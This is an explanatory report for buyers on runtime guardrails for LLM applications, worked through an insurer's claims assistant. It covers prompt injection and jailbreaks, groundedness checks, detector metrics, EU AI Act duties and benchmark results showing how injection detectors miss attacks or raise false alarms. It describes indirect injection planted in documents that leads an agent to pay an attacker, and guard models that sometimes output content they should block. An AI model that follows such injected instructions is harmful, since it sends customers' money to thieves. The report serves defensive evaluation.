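# Choosing runtime guardrails for high-risk AI systems: speed, catch rates and security monitoring

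## What is a runtime guardrail, and what is it asked to catch?

A runtime guardrail is a check that runs while an AI application is in use. It inspects the text that goes into a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude), the text that comes out, or the actions that the model asks other software to carry out. It can then, for example, stop a request, remove a card number or hold a payment until a person has looked at it. Guardrails work alongside other defences, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and testing it before release.

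Organisations want runtime guardrails to protect against attacks, where someone supplies text that makes the model do something its operator did not want, and errors, where the model confidently gives an answer that the documents it was given do not support. Both risks appear in the 2026 top ten for LLM applications from OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation for software security. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), practitioners ranked prompt injection first, excessive agency (a model with more tools, permissions or autonomy than its task needs) third, and misinformation seventh.

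That ranking reflects concern more than recorded harm. OWASP concedes that by raw incident counts, prompt injection would not make the top ten, while misinformation would sit near the top. Its explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clear exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but it is difficult to check because nobody can count the attacks that a defence prevented. An insurer or a hospital has reason to take misinformation as seriously as prompt injection.

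### One request through an insurer's assistant

Suppose an insurer gives its claims staff an assistant that reads claim documents, uses the insurer's policy texts to answer questions, and can issue a payment through a tool. A tool is software that the model calls by writing a structured request, and an agent is a system that works through a task by calling tools. A claims handler asks the assistant whether a customer's policy covers a burst pipe and, if it does, to pay the repair bill. The bill is £3,200 and the excess, the part of the loss that the customer pays, is £500, so the right payment is £2,700.

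The first place to put a check is the user prompt, which here is the handler's message. The handler might try to talk the assistant out of its payment rules, or might innocently paste in a customer's medical history that the model doesn't need.

The application then retrieves the relevant policy clauses and the claim file and gives them to the model along with the question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Each retrieved document is a second inspection point, and is harder to check because the insurer wrote the policy but a claimant or a builder wrote most of the claim file. A repair report can contain instructions aimed at the model. Retrieval can also return last year's edition of the policy, an error that no tool built to detect attacks will flag.

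Next the assistant looks up the builder's bank details. The tool result is the third point, and it has the same weakness as the claim file if outsiders can write to the record. The fourth point is the tool call proposing the payment. The amount or account may be wrong, or nobody may have asked for a payment. The last point is the final answer to the handler, which may misstate the excess or disclose another customer's details.

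Suppliers divide this path differently. Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry platform lists four points: user input, tool call, tool response and output. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, which describes the open-source NeMo Guardrails library, lists a separate stage for filtering retrieved documents. Which stages go unchecked matters more than what they are called. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, the manual for a Python framework, describes an input check that covers only the user's prompt, on the first model request of a run. Tool arguments and tool results pass unchecked unless the developer adds a tool guardrail. In Foundry, an agent's own guardrail completely overrides the one on the underlying model, so an agent guardrail with no controls on tool calls leaves those calls unscanned, whatever the model's settings. An insurer using either product could truthfully report that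 it had a guardrail even if no guardrail checked the payment.

### Injection and jailbreak

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because applications combine the developer's instructions and untrusted content in a single prompt. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that current models enforce no security boundary between the two. Databases once had a similar problem, SQL injection, which programmers solved with queries that keep data from running as a command. Language models don't separate data from commands this way, because they only predict what comes next in the text. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be eliminated the way SQL injection can be, and advises buyers to beware of any product whose maker claims to "stop"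 it.

In direct injection, the attacker is a user who types instructions into the application, while in indirect injection the attacker plants them in something the application will read later. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, which a recruiter's system treats as an order to approve the candidate. The insurer's equivalent is the claimant's repair report. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes the two types by whether the attacker controls queries to the model or outside resources such as documents and web pages.

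A successful injection can do more harm when the model has access to tools. David C puts the worst case at whatever would follow from giving the attacker direct access to those tools. This is a strong argument for limits that do not depend on detection. If the insurer's payment tool blocks any payment above £5,000, or to any account that the insurer has not already verified, the harm from a successful injection is limited. OWASP similarly advises developers to assume that somebody will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict what the model can do and access.

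A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from injections by their target. A jailbreak targets the model's safety training and need not touch the application's instructions, which are what an injection targets. Because an injection need not ask for anything a model would normally refuse, a filter that looks for harmful content can miss it. For example, such a filter will not flag a request to pay £2,700 into a bank account, even when the account belongs to a thief.

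Vendors use these words loosely. Microsoft uses "jailbreaks" for direct prompt attacks in general, so anyone comparing two products' catch rates has to find out which attacks each vendor counted. Jacob and colleagues also argue that ordinary chatbot traffic contains almost no injections, because users are unlikely to attack themselves. That seems right for a plain chatbot, the case they have in mind, but it applies poorly to the insurer, where a dishonest handler with access to a payment tool would be attacking the employer.

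### Unsupported answers and false answers

"Hallucination" has several meanings in the literature. For a guardrail in a RAG system, the useful narrow meaning is a statement in an answer that the supplied sources do not support. A groundedness checker is a guardrail that tests for this by comparing the answer with those sources only, without checking it against outside information.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, make the difference exact. They treat an answer as a set of claims and compare each claim with a reference text. The answer fails on faithfulness if it contains any claim that the reference does not support, so a single unsupported claim is enough. It fails on factual correctness only if a claim contradicts the reference, or if a specific, checkable claim is untrue. Lack of support is the weaker condition,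 since a text can be silent on a claim without contradicting it. Applied to the insurer, the two tests give these results:

| Statement in the answer | What the retrieved policy text contains | Unsupported? | False? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The excess is £500 | An excess of £500 | No | No |
| The excess is £250 | An excess of £500 | Yes | Yes |
| The customer can take a dispute to the ombudsman | Nothing on disputes, though the statement is true | Yes | No |
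| Customers have 30 days to report a loss | 30 days, but in last year's edition; the limit is now 14 | No | Yes |

Valjakka and colleagues focus on the third row. They had people label 900 question-and-answer pairs for factual correctness and found that automatic labellers testing for faithfulness tended to mark true additions as hallucinations. Faithfulness is often the intended test in RAG, and they do not conclude that it is the wrong test everywhere. An insurer, for example, may well want its assistant to keep to the policy text and leave out general knowledge.

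The fourth row follows from the same definitions and is more dangerous, because the checker passes the answer. A checker that also corrects answers could do further harm. In an example from Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, an answer gives an interest rate as 5%, the source, dated July 2024, gives it as 4.5%, and the service's optional correction feature changes the answer to 4.5%. If the rate had since risen to 5%, the feature would have replaced a true answer with an outdated one. Microsoft tells customers to keep their sources accurate and current, and a groundedness checker's reliability depends on their doing so.

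Definitions also differ between benchmarks. *HalluLens* (2025) likewise separates hallucination from factual error, but it counts the model's training data as a source along with the user's input. By that definition, the remark about the ombudsman is probably not a hallucination, since a model could easily have learned it in training.

### From a score to an action

Many detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it triggers an action. AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter* describes the record that Amazon's cloud service Bedrock returns for a groundedness check. It contains a score and a threshold, each between 0 and 1, and an action, either "BLOCKED" or "NONE". With a threshold of 0.75, Bedrock would block an answer that scores 0.62.

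The effect of raising a threshold is easy to get wrong because it depends on what the guardrail scores. An injection detector usually scores suspicion and acts on scores above the threshold, so a higher threshold lets more through. Bedrock scores how well the source supports the answer and acts on scores below the threshold, so a higher threshold blocks more. AWS suggests a high threshold for customer-facing applications in finance, where tolerance for inaccurate content is low.

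Blocking is only one possible response:

- **Allow.** The text or the tool call goes ahead unchanged.
- **Flag.** It goes ahead, but the guardrail records the finding. AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilterConfig* offers this as an alternative to blocking.
- **Redact.** The guardrail removes or replaces part of the text and passes on the rest.
- **Regenerate.** The model tries again, with an instruction about what was wrong.
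- **Block.** The text or the tool call stops there.
- **Send to a person.** The action waits for somebody's approval.

Some actions make sense only at certain points. Pydantic's framework permits human approval only for a tool call that has not yet run. It permits a retry after a tool has returned its result, with a warning that the tool has already acted and will run again. With a payment tool, the retry would pay the builder twice. Pydantic's ready-made filter for personal data redacts international bank account numbers, which is sensible in an answer to a customer but unhelpful in a prompt instructing the assistant to pay into one of those accounts.

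Guardrail flags are useful only if somebody reads them. In a large organisation, that is the job of the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches for attacks and responds to them. The SOC uses a security information and event management system (SIEM), which collects logs from across the organisation and makes them searchable. Guardrail findings belong in the SIEM because a single finding rarely means much. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal them early. Splunk's *Runtime AI guardrails*, a product page from a company that also sells a SIEM, promises a log entry for every decision, with the proposed action, the policy that applied and the outcome.

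### Counting catches and false alarms

As an example with invented figures, suppose the insurer tests an injection detector at two thresholds on 1,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks and 900 are harmless.

| | Total | Flagged at threshold 0.5 | Flagged at threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Harmless requests | 900 | 45 | 9 |

The catch rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags, which is 80% at the lower threshold and 60% at the higher. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless requests that it flags, which is 5% (45 out of 900) at the lower threshold and 1% (9 out of 900) at the higher. Precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks, which is 64% (80 out of 125) at the lower threshold and 87% (60 out of 69) at the higher.

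Precision, unlike the other two measures, depends on the mix of traffic. One request in ten is an attack in this test, but attacks are usually far rarer in live use, so precision drops even if the detector performs just as well. Jacob and colleagues therefore choose thresholds that keep the FPR very low, then measure how many attacks the detector still catches.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate, which is twice their product divided by their sum. It is 0.71 at both thresholds, even though one lets 20 attacks through and interrupts 45 honest requests, while the other lets 40 through and interrupts 9. Which threshold is better depends on what a missed attack costs the insurer compared with an interrupted claim, which F1 doesn't take into account.

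AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless request, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It is also the area under the curve that plots catch rate against FPR as the threshold moves. Joining the two settings in the table and the curve's fixed ends with straight lines gives a respectable-sounding AUROC of about 0.89. However, more than nine-tenths of that area lies where the FPR is above 5%, and an insurer that cannot accept stopping one harmless request in twenty will never run the detector there. A vendor that publishes only an AUROC or an F1 leaves out what a buyer most needs, the catch rate at a tolerable FPR.

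### The forms in which guardrails come

The most basic form is an open-weight model, a trained detector that anyone can download and run on their own machines, such as Meta's Llama Guard or Prompt Guard. Text need not leave the organisation, but the model only classifies it. The insurer's engineers have to write the software that calls the model and acts on the result.

Software frameworks supply that surrounding machinery. Pydantic's lets a developer attach a check to the prompt, the tool calls and the output, and acts on the result. The developer still has to find a good check. The framework's built-in detectors match patterns such as card numbers, and Pydantic acknowledges that pattern-matching does not find prompt injection, "which is ordinary language".

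With a cloud service, the supplier runs the detectors. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes one that checks a model's response against a source and the user's question. The customer has to work within the supplier's limits. Microsoft's groundedness control, still in preview, works for models in Foundry but not for agents. If the insurer built its assistant as a Foundry agent so that it could make payments, it would need a groundedness check from elsewhere.

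A gateway is a server that all of an organisation's model traffic passes through, so one set of rules can cover many applications. TrueFoundry runs checks before and after each model call and each tool call, and it blocks a tool if the check before the call fails. Gateways often use another company's detectors, so a single product may depend on two suppliers. For example, LiteLLM's *Microsoft Purview Guardrail* shows how to make the gateway call a Microsoft service, either after the model has responded or only for logging.

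Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a directory updated on 20 November 2026, lists 17 products, all with lab results marked "pending". Five are open source or have an open-source edition. Two of those five are LLM Guard, which its owners archived in July 2026 and no longer maintain, and Vigil, whose code last changed in January 2024. An insurer that built on either would now have to maintain it itself.

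## What does a high-risk use demand of a guardrail?

The insurer's claims assistant is probably not high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but it is high-risk in the ordinary sense, because a mistake can send a customer's money to a thief.

### Which uses count as high-risk

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has two routes to high-risk status, according to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026). The first covers AI safety components of products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as lifts. The second covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan (European Commission, *AI Act*).

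Hadjistyllis (2026), writing for European actuaries in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, explains that the list covers insurance only for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The assistant that pays for burst pipes falls outside this category because it deals with home insurance and only handles claims. William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, a law firm's reading of the Commission's draft guidelines, confirms that the category excludes systems used solely for claims management. If the insurer later let the assistant suggest premiums for health policies, that exclusion would no longer apply. The assistant would be high-risk, and adding a fraud-detection function would not change that.

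The draft guidelines are not binding. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, and regulators will start from the Commission's interpretation. The insurer in the example works in pounds, which suggests it is British, and the Act applies to a British firm only if it supplies the system in the EU or people there use the system's output.

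NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. If the assistant understates the excess by £250, a phone call can put it right. A payment of £2,700 to a thief may be lost for good, and a hospital assistant that gives the wrong dose can do irreversible harm. These differences in harm are a better guide than the legal label to how strict each check should be.

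### Which duties apply in December 2026

The Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

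The duty to report serious incidents is in Article 73, outside the postponed sections, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, it concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems have been postponed. The amended Act also exempts most systems that reach the market before the high-risk rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. It is therefore hard to see what anyone would have to report under Article 73 today, though a firm with a serious incident should ask a lawyer before relying on that reading.

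An assistant launched now could still qualify for the same exemption after December 2027. Relying on it seems unwise, because companies keep giving assistants new models and tools, and a significant design change makes all the duties apply. Public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

A European Union ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. A provider whose system is not meant to generate such material, but foreseeably could, needs adequate safeguards, and the EU's legislators list "runtime prompt guardrails" among the possible ones. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, allowing for foreseeable attempts to get round them. This test is useful for guardrails in general,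 but it sets no numerical threshold.

### What the provider and the deployer must do

The Act divides its duties between the provider and the deployer. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. An insurer that builds its own assistant is both, even if it buys the model and the guardrail from other companies.

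| Duty | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Build in automatic logs; keep those it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Design for an appropriate level; declare the accuracy metrics | Follow the instructions for use; monitor the system |
| Human oversight | Build the means to understand, override and stop the system | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
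| Serious incidents | Investigate, and report to the authority | Tell the provider first, then the authority |

**Logging.** The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, so it does not expressly require a record of each guardrail verdict. However, a blocked attempt to steal money would very likely be relevant to spotting risks.

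*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight. For example, a log might show that a guardrail flagged a payment and that a handler approved it, but not whether the handler saw the reason for the flag. This is a good reason to record more, but the paper may overstate what the law requires, since Article 12 requires only traceability appropriate to the system's purpose.

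Other law, including data protection law, can override the six-month minimum. This matters for guardrails because their logs may contain the medical history that a check was meant to remove. According to SpringLex, an online copy of the Act, financial institutions can meet the deployer's monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider has to state the accuracy level and its metrics in the instructions for use, but the article sets no minimum figure. Robustness means coping with errors and faults, for instance through a backup or a fail-safe plan, and this includes what happens when a guardrail stops responding. The cybersecurity requirement covers inputs designed to make a model err, which describes prompt injection, although the article does not name it. Where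 appropriate, the provider's measures must prevent, detect and respond to such attacks, which is a legal reason to send guardrail findings to a security team.

**Human oversight.** Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. A claims handler whose screen offers only "approve" and "reject" can't oversee the system well, because they also need to see what the guardrail found and in which document.

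The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. One stolen repair payment probably would not qualify, so most guardrail misses would not have to be reported to a regulator. The general reporting deadline is 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, with 10 days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. Before telling the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect an inquiry into the cause. Changing a detector's threshold before then could affect the inquiry unless the old settings are on record.

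If a guardrail supplier's component goes into a high-risk system, the supplier and the system's provider must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. The European Union's amendments make breaches of this rule punishable by fines. Makers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. An insurer that downloads a free detector therefore has to identify the detector's weaknesses itself.

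A company can face a similar gap when it turns somebody else's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider normally has to disclose known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing, but not if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A buyer should check for this prohibition before signing.

### What voluntary guidance adds

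OWASP dates the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM applications to 3 August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the full order:

1. prompt injection
2. sensitive information disclosure
3. excessive agency
4. supply chain risks
5. data and model poisoning
6. unbounded consumption
7. misinformation
8. hidden context exposure
9. vector and embedding weaknesses
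10. improper output handling

A product that inspects text in live use can help with perhaps half of the OWASP Top 10 risks. It cannot detect tampering with a model's training data, and it does little to protect against a compromised software supplier. Buyers therefore need to ask any vendor that claims to "cover the OWASP Top 10" how its product handles each item.

For this edition, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) checked expert opinion against thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says the experts and the incident data agree most clearly on excessive agency. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, repeats OWASP's advice to restrict what a model can do. Both men work for companies that sell security products, but the advice is also a reason not to rely on any single product. The project has also taken over the Agent Control Standard, which is intended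 to help developers enforce such limits while an agent runs.

NIST's framework is voluntary too, and broader. It advises organisations to measure performance in conditions similar to actual use, evaluate security, and have a way to switch off a system that behaves outside its intended purpose. In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which includes prompt injection and "confabulation", NIST's word for false content that a model presents confidently. Under the framework, each organisation decides how much risk to accept.

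### The number that the buyer has to supply

Neither the Act nor NIST's framework sets a minimum catch rate, a maximum false-positive rate or a time limit for checks. OWASP's list gives explanations, attack scenarios and mitigations, but it doesn't set a performance standard either.

European standards may eventually fill part of the gap, since a system that conforms to them is presumed to comply with the Act. But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines for these standards and only one published so far, on quality management. That standard concerns how a provider organises its work, so it is unlikely to set a pass mark for injection detectors.

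A single legal figure would probably be a poor one anyway, because the right catch rate depends on the harm. A buyer can work out a first estimate:

required catch rate = 1 − (tolerable loss ÷ loss with no guardrail)

As an invented example, suppose the insurer expects 20 payment attacks a year, each of which would steal £2,700, and can tolerate losses of £10,000 a year. With no guardrail it would lose £54,000, so the guardrail must catch about 82% of the attacks. Now suppose a person checks every payment above £1,000 and reliably spots the fraudulent ones. Each attack can then steal at most £1,000, so the loss with no guardrail falls to at most £20,000 and a catch rate of 50% is enough.

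The estimate does not hold if attackers can keep trying until something works, or can split one theft into many small payments. It still shows how much a simple limit on the payment tool can reduce what the detector has to catch. A hospital cannot make the same calculation, because no fatal error is tolerable and no detector catches everything. Its assistant should not be able to act on a dose until a clinician has checked it.

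### Requirements that a buyer can test

The insurer can use the Act's duties as a specification even though its assistant is probably outside the high-risk list. It can check whether a supplier's product does what each duty requires.

| Basis | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | The guardrail records every verdict automatically, and every failure to answer | Send 100 known requests, interrupt the service during ten of them, and count the records |
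| Articles 19 and 26 | The buyer can retrieve logs for at least six months | Check the retention setting, export an old record, and ask what happens to the logs when the contract ends |
| Article 15, accuracy | The supplier states a catch rate and a false-positive rate at a named threshold | Measure both at that threshold on the buyer's own labelled examples |
| Article 15, robustness | A payment stops if its guardrail does not respond | Disconnect the guardrail and request a payment |
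| Article 15, cybersecurity | Checks cover prompts, retrieved documents, tool results, tool calls and answers | Put a harmless test item at each point and see which ones the guardrail flags |
| Article 14 | Staff can see the reason for a flag, overrule it and stop the assistant | Ask a claims handler to do all three without help from an engineer |
| Article 73 | Staff can reconstruct what happened, including the guardrail's version and threshold | Pick a payment from last month and ask for its full history |
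| Article 25 | The supplier discloses known failures and allows testing | Read the contract and ask for the list of failures |
| OWASP | Limits on tools hold even when the detector misses an attack | Switch off the detector in a test system and try to pay an unverified account |
| The buyer's own limits | The guardrail meets the required catch rate, false-positive rate and response time | Measure all three together, at the busiest expected level of traffic |

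The insurer needs to provide the figures for the last row, and it should write them down before it sees any supplier's results. Otherwise it will be tempted to set the pass mark at whatever its preferred product scored.

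## How do injection detectors work, and how many attacks do they catch?

By the insurer's estimate, a detector needs to catch about 82% of payment attacks, or 50% if a person checks every payment above £1,000. One popular free detector caught 86% of attacks in one 2026 study, which is above the higher threshold, but 8% of indirect injections in another study that year. Both figures are probably sound, and the way a detector reaches its verdict helps explain why they differ.

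### Pattern rules and word counts

The simplest detector is a list of patterns. In *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for injection detectors, Shire and Kim (2026) wrote rules for four warning signs: phrases that cancel earlier instructions, requests to reveal the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model), role-play, and encoded text. A single match flagged the prompt. On ordinary test data, the rules raised no false alarms but caught only 3.5% of the attacks. Rules cannot catch an attack that nobody wrote a pattern for, and an instruction can be worded in endless ways. Their one real advantage is that an analyst can see exactly which pattern matched.

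A word-frequency model learns its own list from labelled examples. Shire and Kim's version counts each word and each pair of neighbouring words, and gives more weight to those that are rare across the training texts (a scheme called TF-IDF). It multiplies each weighted count x by a learned coefficient w, adds the results to a constant b, and converts the total s into a probability:

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

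probability of attack = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

Some of the highest coefficients were for "tool" (5.9), "internal" (5.8), "disregard" (5.2) and "system" (5.1). The words "tool" and "internal" therefore raise the score of a builder's report that mentions tool hire and an internal wall, though other words may outweigh them. Word order hardly affects the score, so the model has little basis for distinguishing a text that gives an instruction from one that discusses it. It gave a score of 0.85 to a harmless request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking.

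### Encoder classifiers

An encoder classifier is a small language model that processes a text once and outputs a score rather than more text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It then repeatedly adjusts those numbers based on the surrounding tokens, so "ignore" gets different numbers in "ignore the smell of damp" and "ignore your instructions". A final layer turns the result into a score. Developers train the model on texts labelled as attacks or harmless.

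ProtectAI's free detector and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 both work this way. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on making agents resist injection, describes a typical set-up for Prompt Guard 2. The classifier scores each tool response separately, and if a response fails, the software replaces all of it with a notice that it found an injection. If a ten-page repair report contained one suspicious sentence, the claims assistant would lose the whole report.

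An encoder classifier normally scores a text without seeing the user's request, so it can lack the context needed to tell whether a line asking for payment into a new account is an ordinary invoice or an attempted theft. Supplying the request may not help. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors, one of which can accept the user's request as extra input. Adding the request raised that detector's false-positive rate on harmless output from simulated customer-service tools from 4% to 70%. Its makers do not document this use, so the test may have been unfair to it.

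Many of these classifiers are also limited to 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 400 words. Prompt Guard 2's instructions are to split longer texts into segments and use the highest score. This covers the whole document, but each extra segment adds a chance of a false alarm. Not every detector processes the whole text, so buyers with long documents should ask how a product handles them.

### Guard models and LLM judges

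A generative guard model is a larger language model trained to write a verdict, such as "unsafe", often with a category of harm. Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are examples. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection, describes how to put either one between an agent and its tools. The guard checks each piece of outside content for attempts to override instructions, and a placeholder replaces whatever it flags. But these models were trained mainly to recognise harmful content, which an injection may not contain.

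A guard model generates text, so it can answer a prompt instead of classifying it, which an encoder classifier cannot do. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts and found that two sometimes did this, producing the content they were meant to block. NVIDIA's model did so in 13.6% of its responses and one of IBM's in 11.1%. These percentages are approximate because Young counted the cases with software that looked for long, chatty replies and checked only a sample by hand. An application should treat any reply that is not a clear verdict as a failed check.

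Young also compared results on prompts from public collections with results on 145 new prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly, but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suspects that public test prompts leaked into the model's training data, but also designed the new prompts to be subtle, so some of the drop may be because they were harder. The study covered harmful requests and jailbreaks, so it provides little evidence about indirect injection.

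An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to give a verdict. It needs no special training, and an organisation can change the policy by rewriting the prompt. It can also take the user's request into account. Liu gave two small judges the request and one tool output, and asked whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The score was the probability that the judge's answer would begin with "yes" rather than "no", so Liu could set a threshold as with any other detector. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the judges caught between 54% and 78% of injections in simulated agent tasks, a decent result for models not trained for the job. Because a judge is itself a language model reading untrusted text, an injection can in principle work on it too.

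### Activation probes

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are called activations, and an activation probe is a simple classifier that reads them. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIShield*, built one as follows:

1. They collected 10,000 clean texts and made another 10,000 with an instruction inserted.
2. They ran each text through Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and recorded every layer's activations at the last token.
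3. For each layer they trained a classifier that uses the same formula as the word-frequency model, with activations in place of word counts. They kept the layer that best separated clean texts from the others.
4. To check a new text, they run it through the model once and score that layer's activations.

The activations at the last token depend on everything before it, and Llama was trained to respond to instructions, so an instruction in the text affects those activations in a way the probe can detect. In its developers' own tests, the probe missed 1.4% of injections and flagged 0.5% of harmless texts. However, it detects instructions whether or not they are malicious, and Zou and colleagues concede that it may flag legitimate ones. Insurance paperwork contains many legitimate instructions, such as "Please pay within 30 days."

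A probe needs access to a model's activations, which a company that rents a closed model usually does not have. If the insurer runs its own open-weight model, a probe can reuse the activations that the model already computes, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes. Otherwise, the insurer has to run a second model just to feed the probe. Probes are also inflexible. The one in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) works with one model and one fixed policy, which covers help with cyberattacks but not injection.

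A probe can also score well by learning something other than the injection itself. Probes for multi-step agents had reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that simple statistics about the conversation, mainly how far along it was, reached 0.91 to 0.98 without using the content. The harmless examples in the usual test came from other moments in the same attacked conversations, so a probe could do well by learning when injections tend to arrive. Training on matched harmless examples removes most of this shortcut.

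### PIDS-Bench: near-perfect scores and many false alarms

Shire and Kim designed their benchmark to measure false alarms as carefully as missed attacks. They assembled 35,000 prompts, about half of them attacks, and held back 3,918 for testing. They trained three of the seven detectors themselves: the word-frequency model and two encoder classifiers, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. ProtectAI's detector and another called DeBERTa-PI came ready-made. Shire and Kim class the remaining two, Prompt Guard 2 and the smallest Llama Guard 3, as general safety models, although Meta built Prompt Guard 2 to detect injections and jailbreaks.

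Five further "stress sets" test particular weaknesses:

- **Hard harmless prompts.** 1,472 prompts that discuss security or resemble instructions but contain no attack. Shire and Kim took 872 from public collections and wrote 600 themselves.
- **Disguised attacks.** 405 attacks with altered text, in styles that also appear in the training data.
- **Specialist subjects.** 2,000 prompts about medicine, law, finance and programming, half of them attacks.
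- **Changed formats.** 1,998 prompts in unfamiliar layouts, such as JSON, a structured format that tools often return. Half are attacks.
- **Attack types.** 2,297 prompts that allow a comparison between six types of attack.

The hard harmless prompts produced the most important results:

| Detector | F1 on the ordinary test | Flagged, of 872 hard harmless prompts from public collections | Flagged, of 600 written for the test |
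|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency model | 0.966 | 46% | 33% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46% | 48% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31% | 48% |
| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 8% | 41% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 83% | 77% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 10% | 22% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.569 | 24% | 10% |

DeBERTa had the best F1, at 0.988, and flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts. But it flagged 31.4% of the hard harmless prompts from public collections, a false-positive rate that readers could not infer from the F1 alone.

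Shire and Kim could not fix the false alarms by moving the threshold. They tried every setting from 0 to 1 on five separately trained copies of each of their own detectors, and none gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 10% or less on the 872 prompts. DeBERTa's lowest false-positive rate with an F1 above 0.95 averaged 22.6%. In the copy they examined most closely, 32% of all the hard harmless prompts scored above 0.9 and 63% scored below 0.1, so a slightly higher threshold would not remove most of the false alarms.

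More training did not reliably fix the false positives either. After Shire and Kim added 419 harmless security-related examples to the training data, DeBERTa's false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on prompts they had written themselves, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections. A vendor that writes its own harmless examples, trains on some and tests on the rest could therefore report in good faith that it had solved the problem, even if its detector still flagged many other harmless prompts. Shire and Kim did not test whether training on examples closer to the public collections would work better.

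Their explanation is that detectors learn the vocabulary and sentence forms of attacks, which also appear in harmless text about security. They can demonstrate this only for the word-frequency model, whose coefficients anyone can read. But the explanation also fits DeBERTa's results. It flagged 59% of the public prompts that contained an explicit instruction, such as a request to play a role, and 25% of the others. Even the handwritten rules, which rarely flagged ordinary text, flagged 23% of the hard harmless set.

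Accuracy also depended on the text's subject and format. DistilBERT caught only 44% of attacks phrased in the language of programming, but nearly all of those in medicine, law and finance. The word-frequency model flagged 25% of harmless legal texts, which would be a problem for anyone processing insurance policies. When Shire and Kim wrapped hard harmless prompts in JSON, DeBERTa flagged 72% of them, compared with 38% of the full set in its original form.

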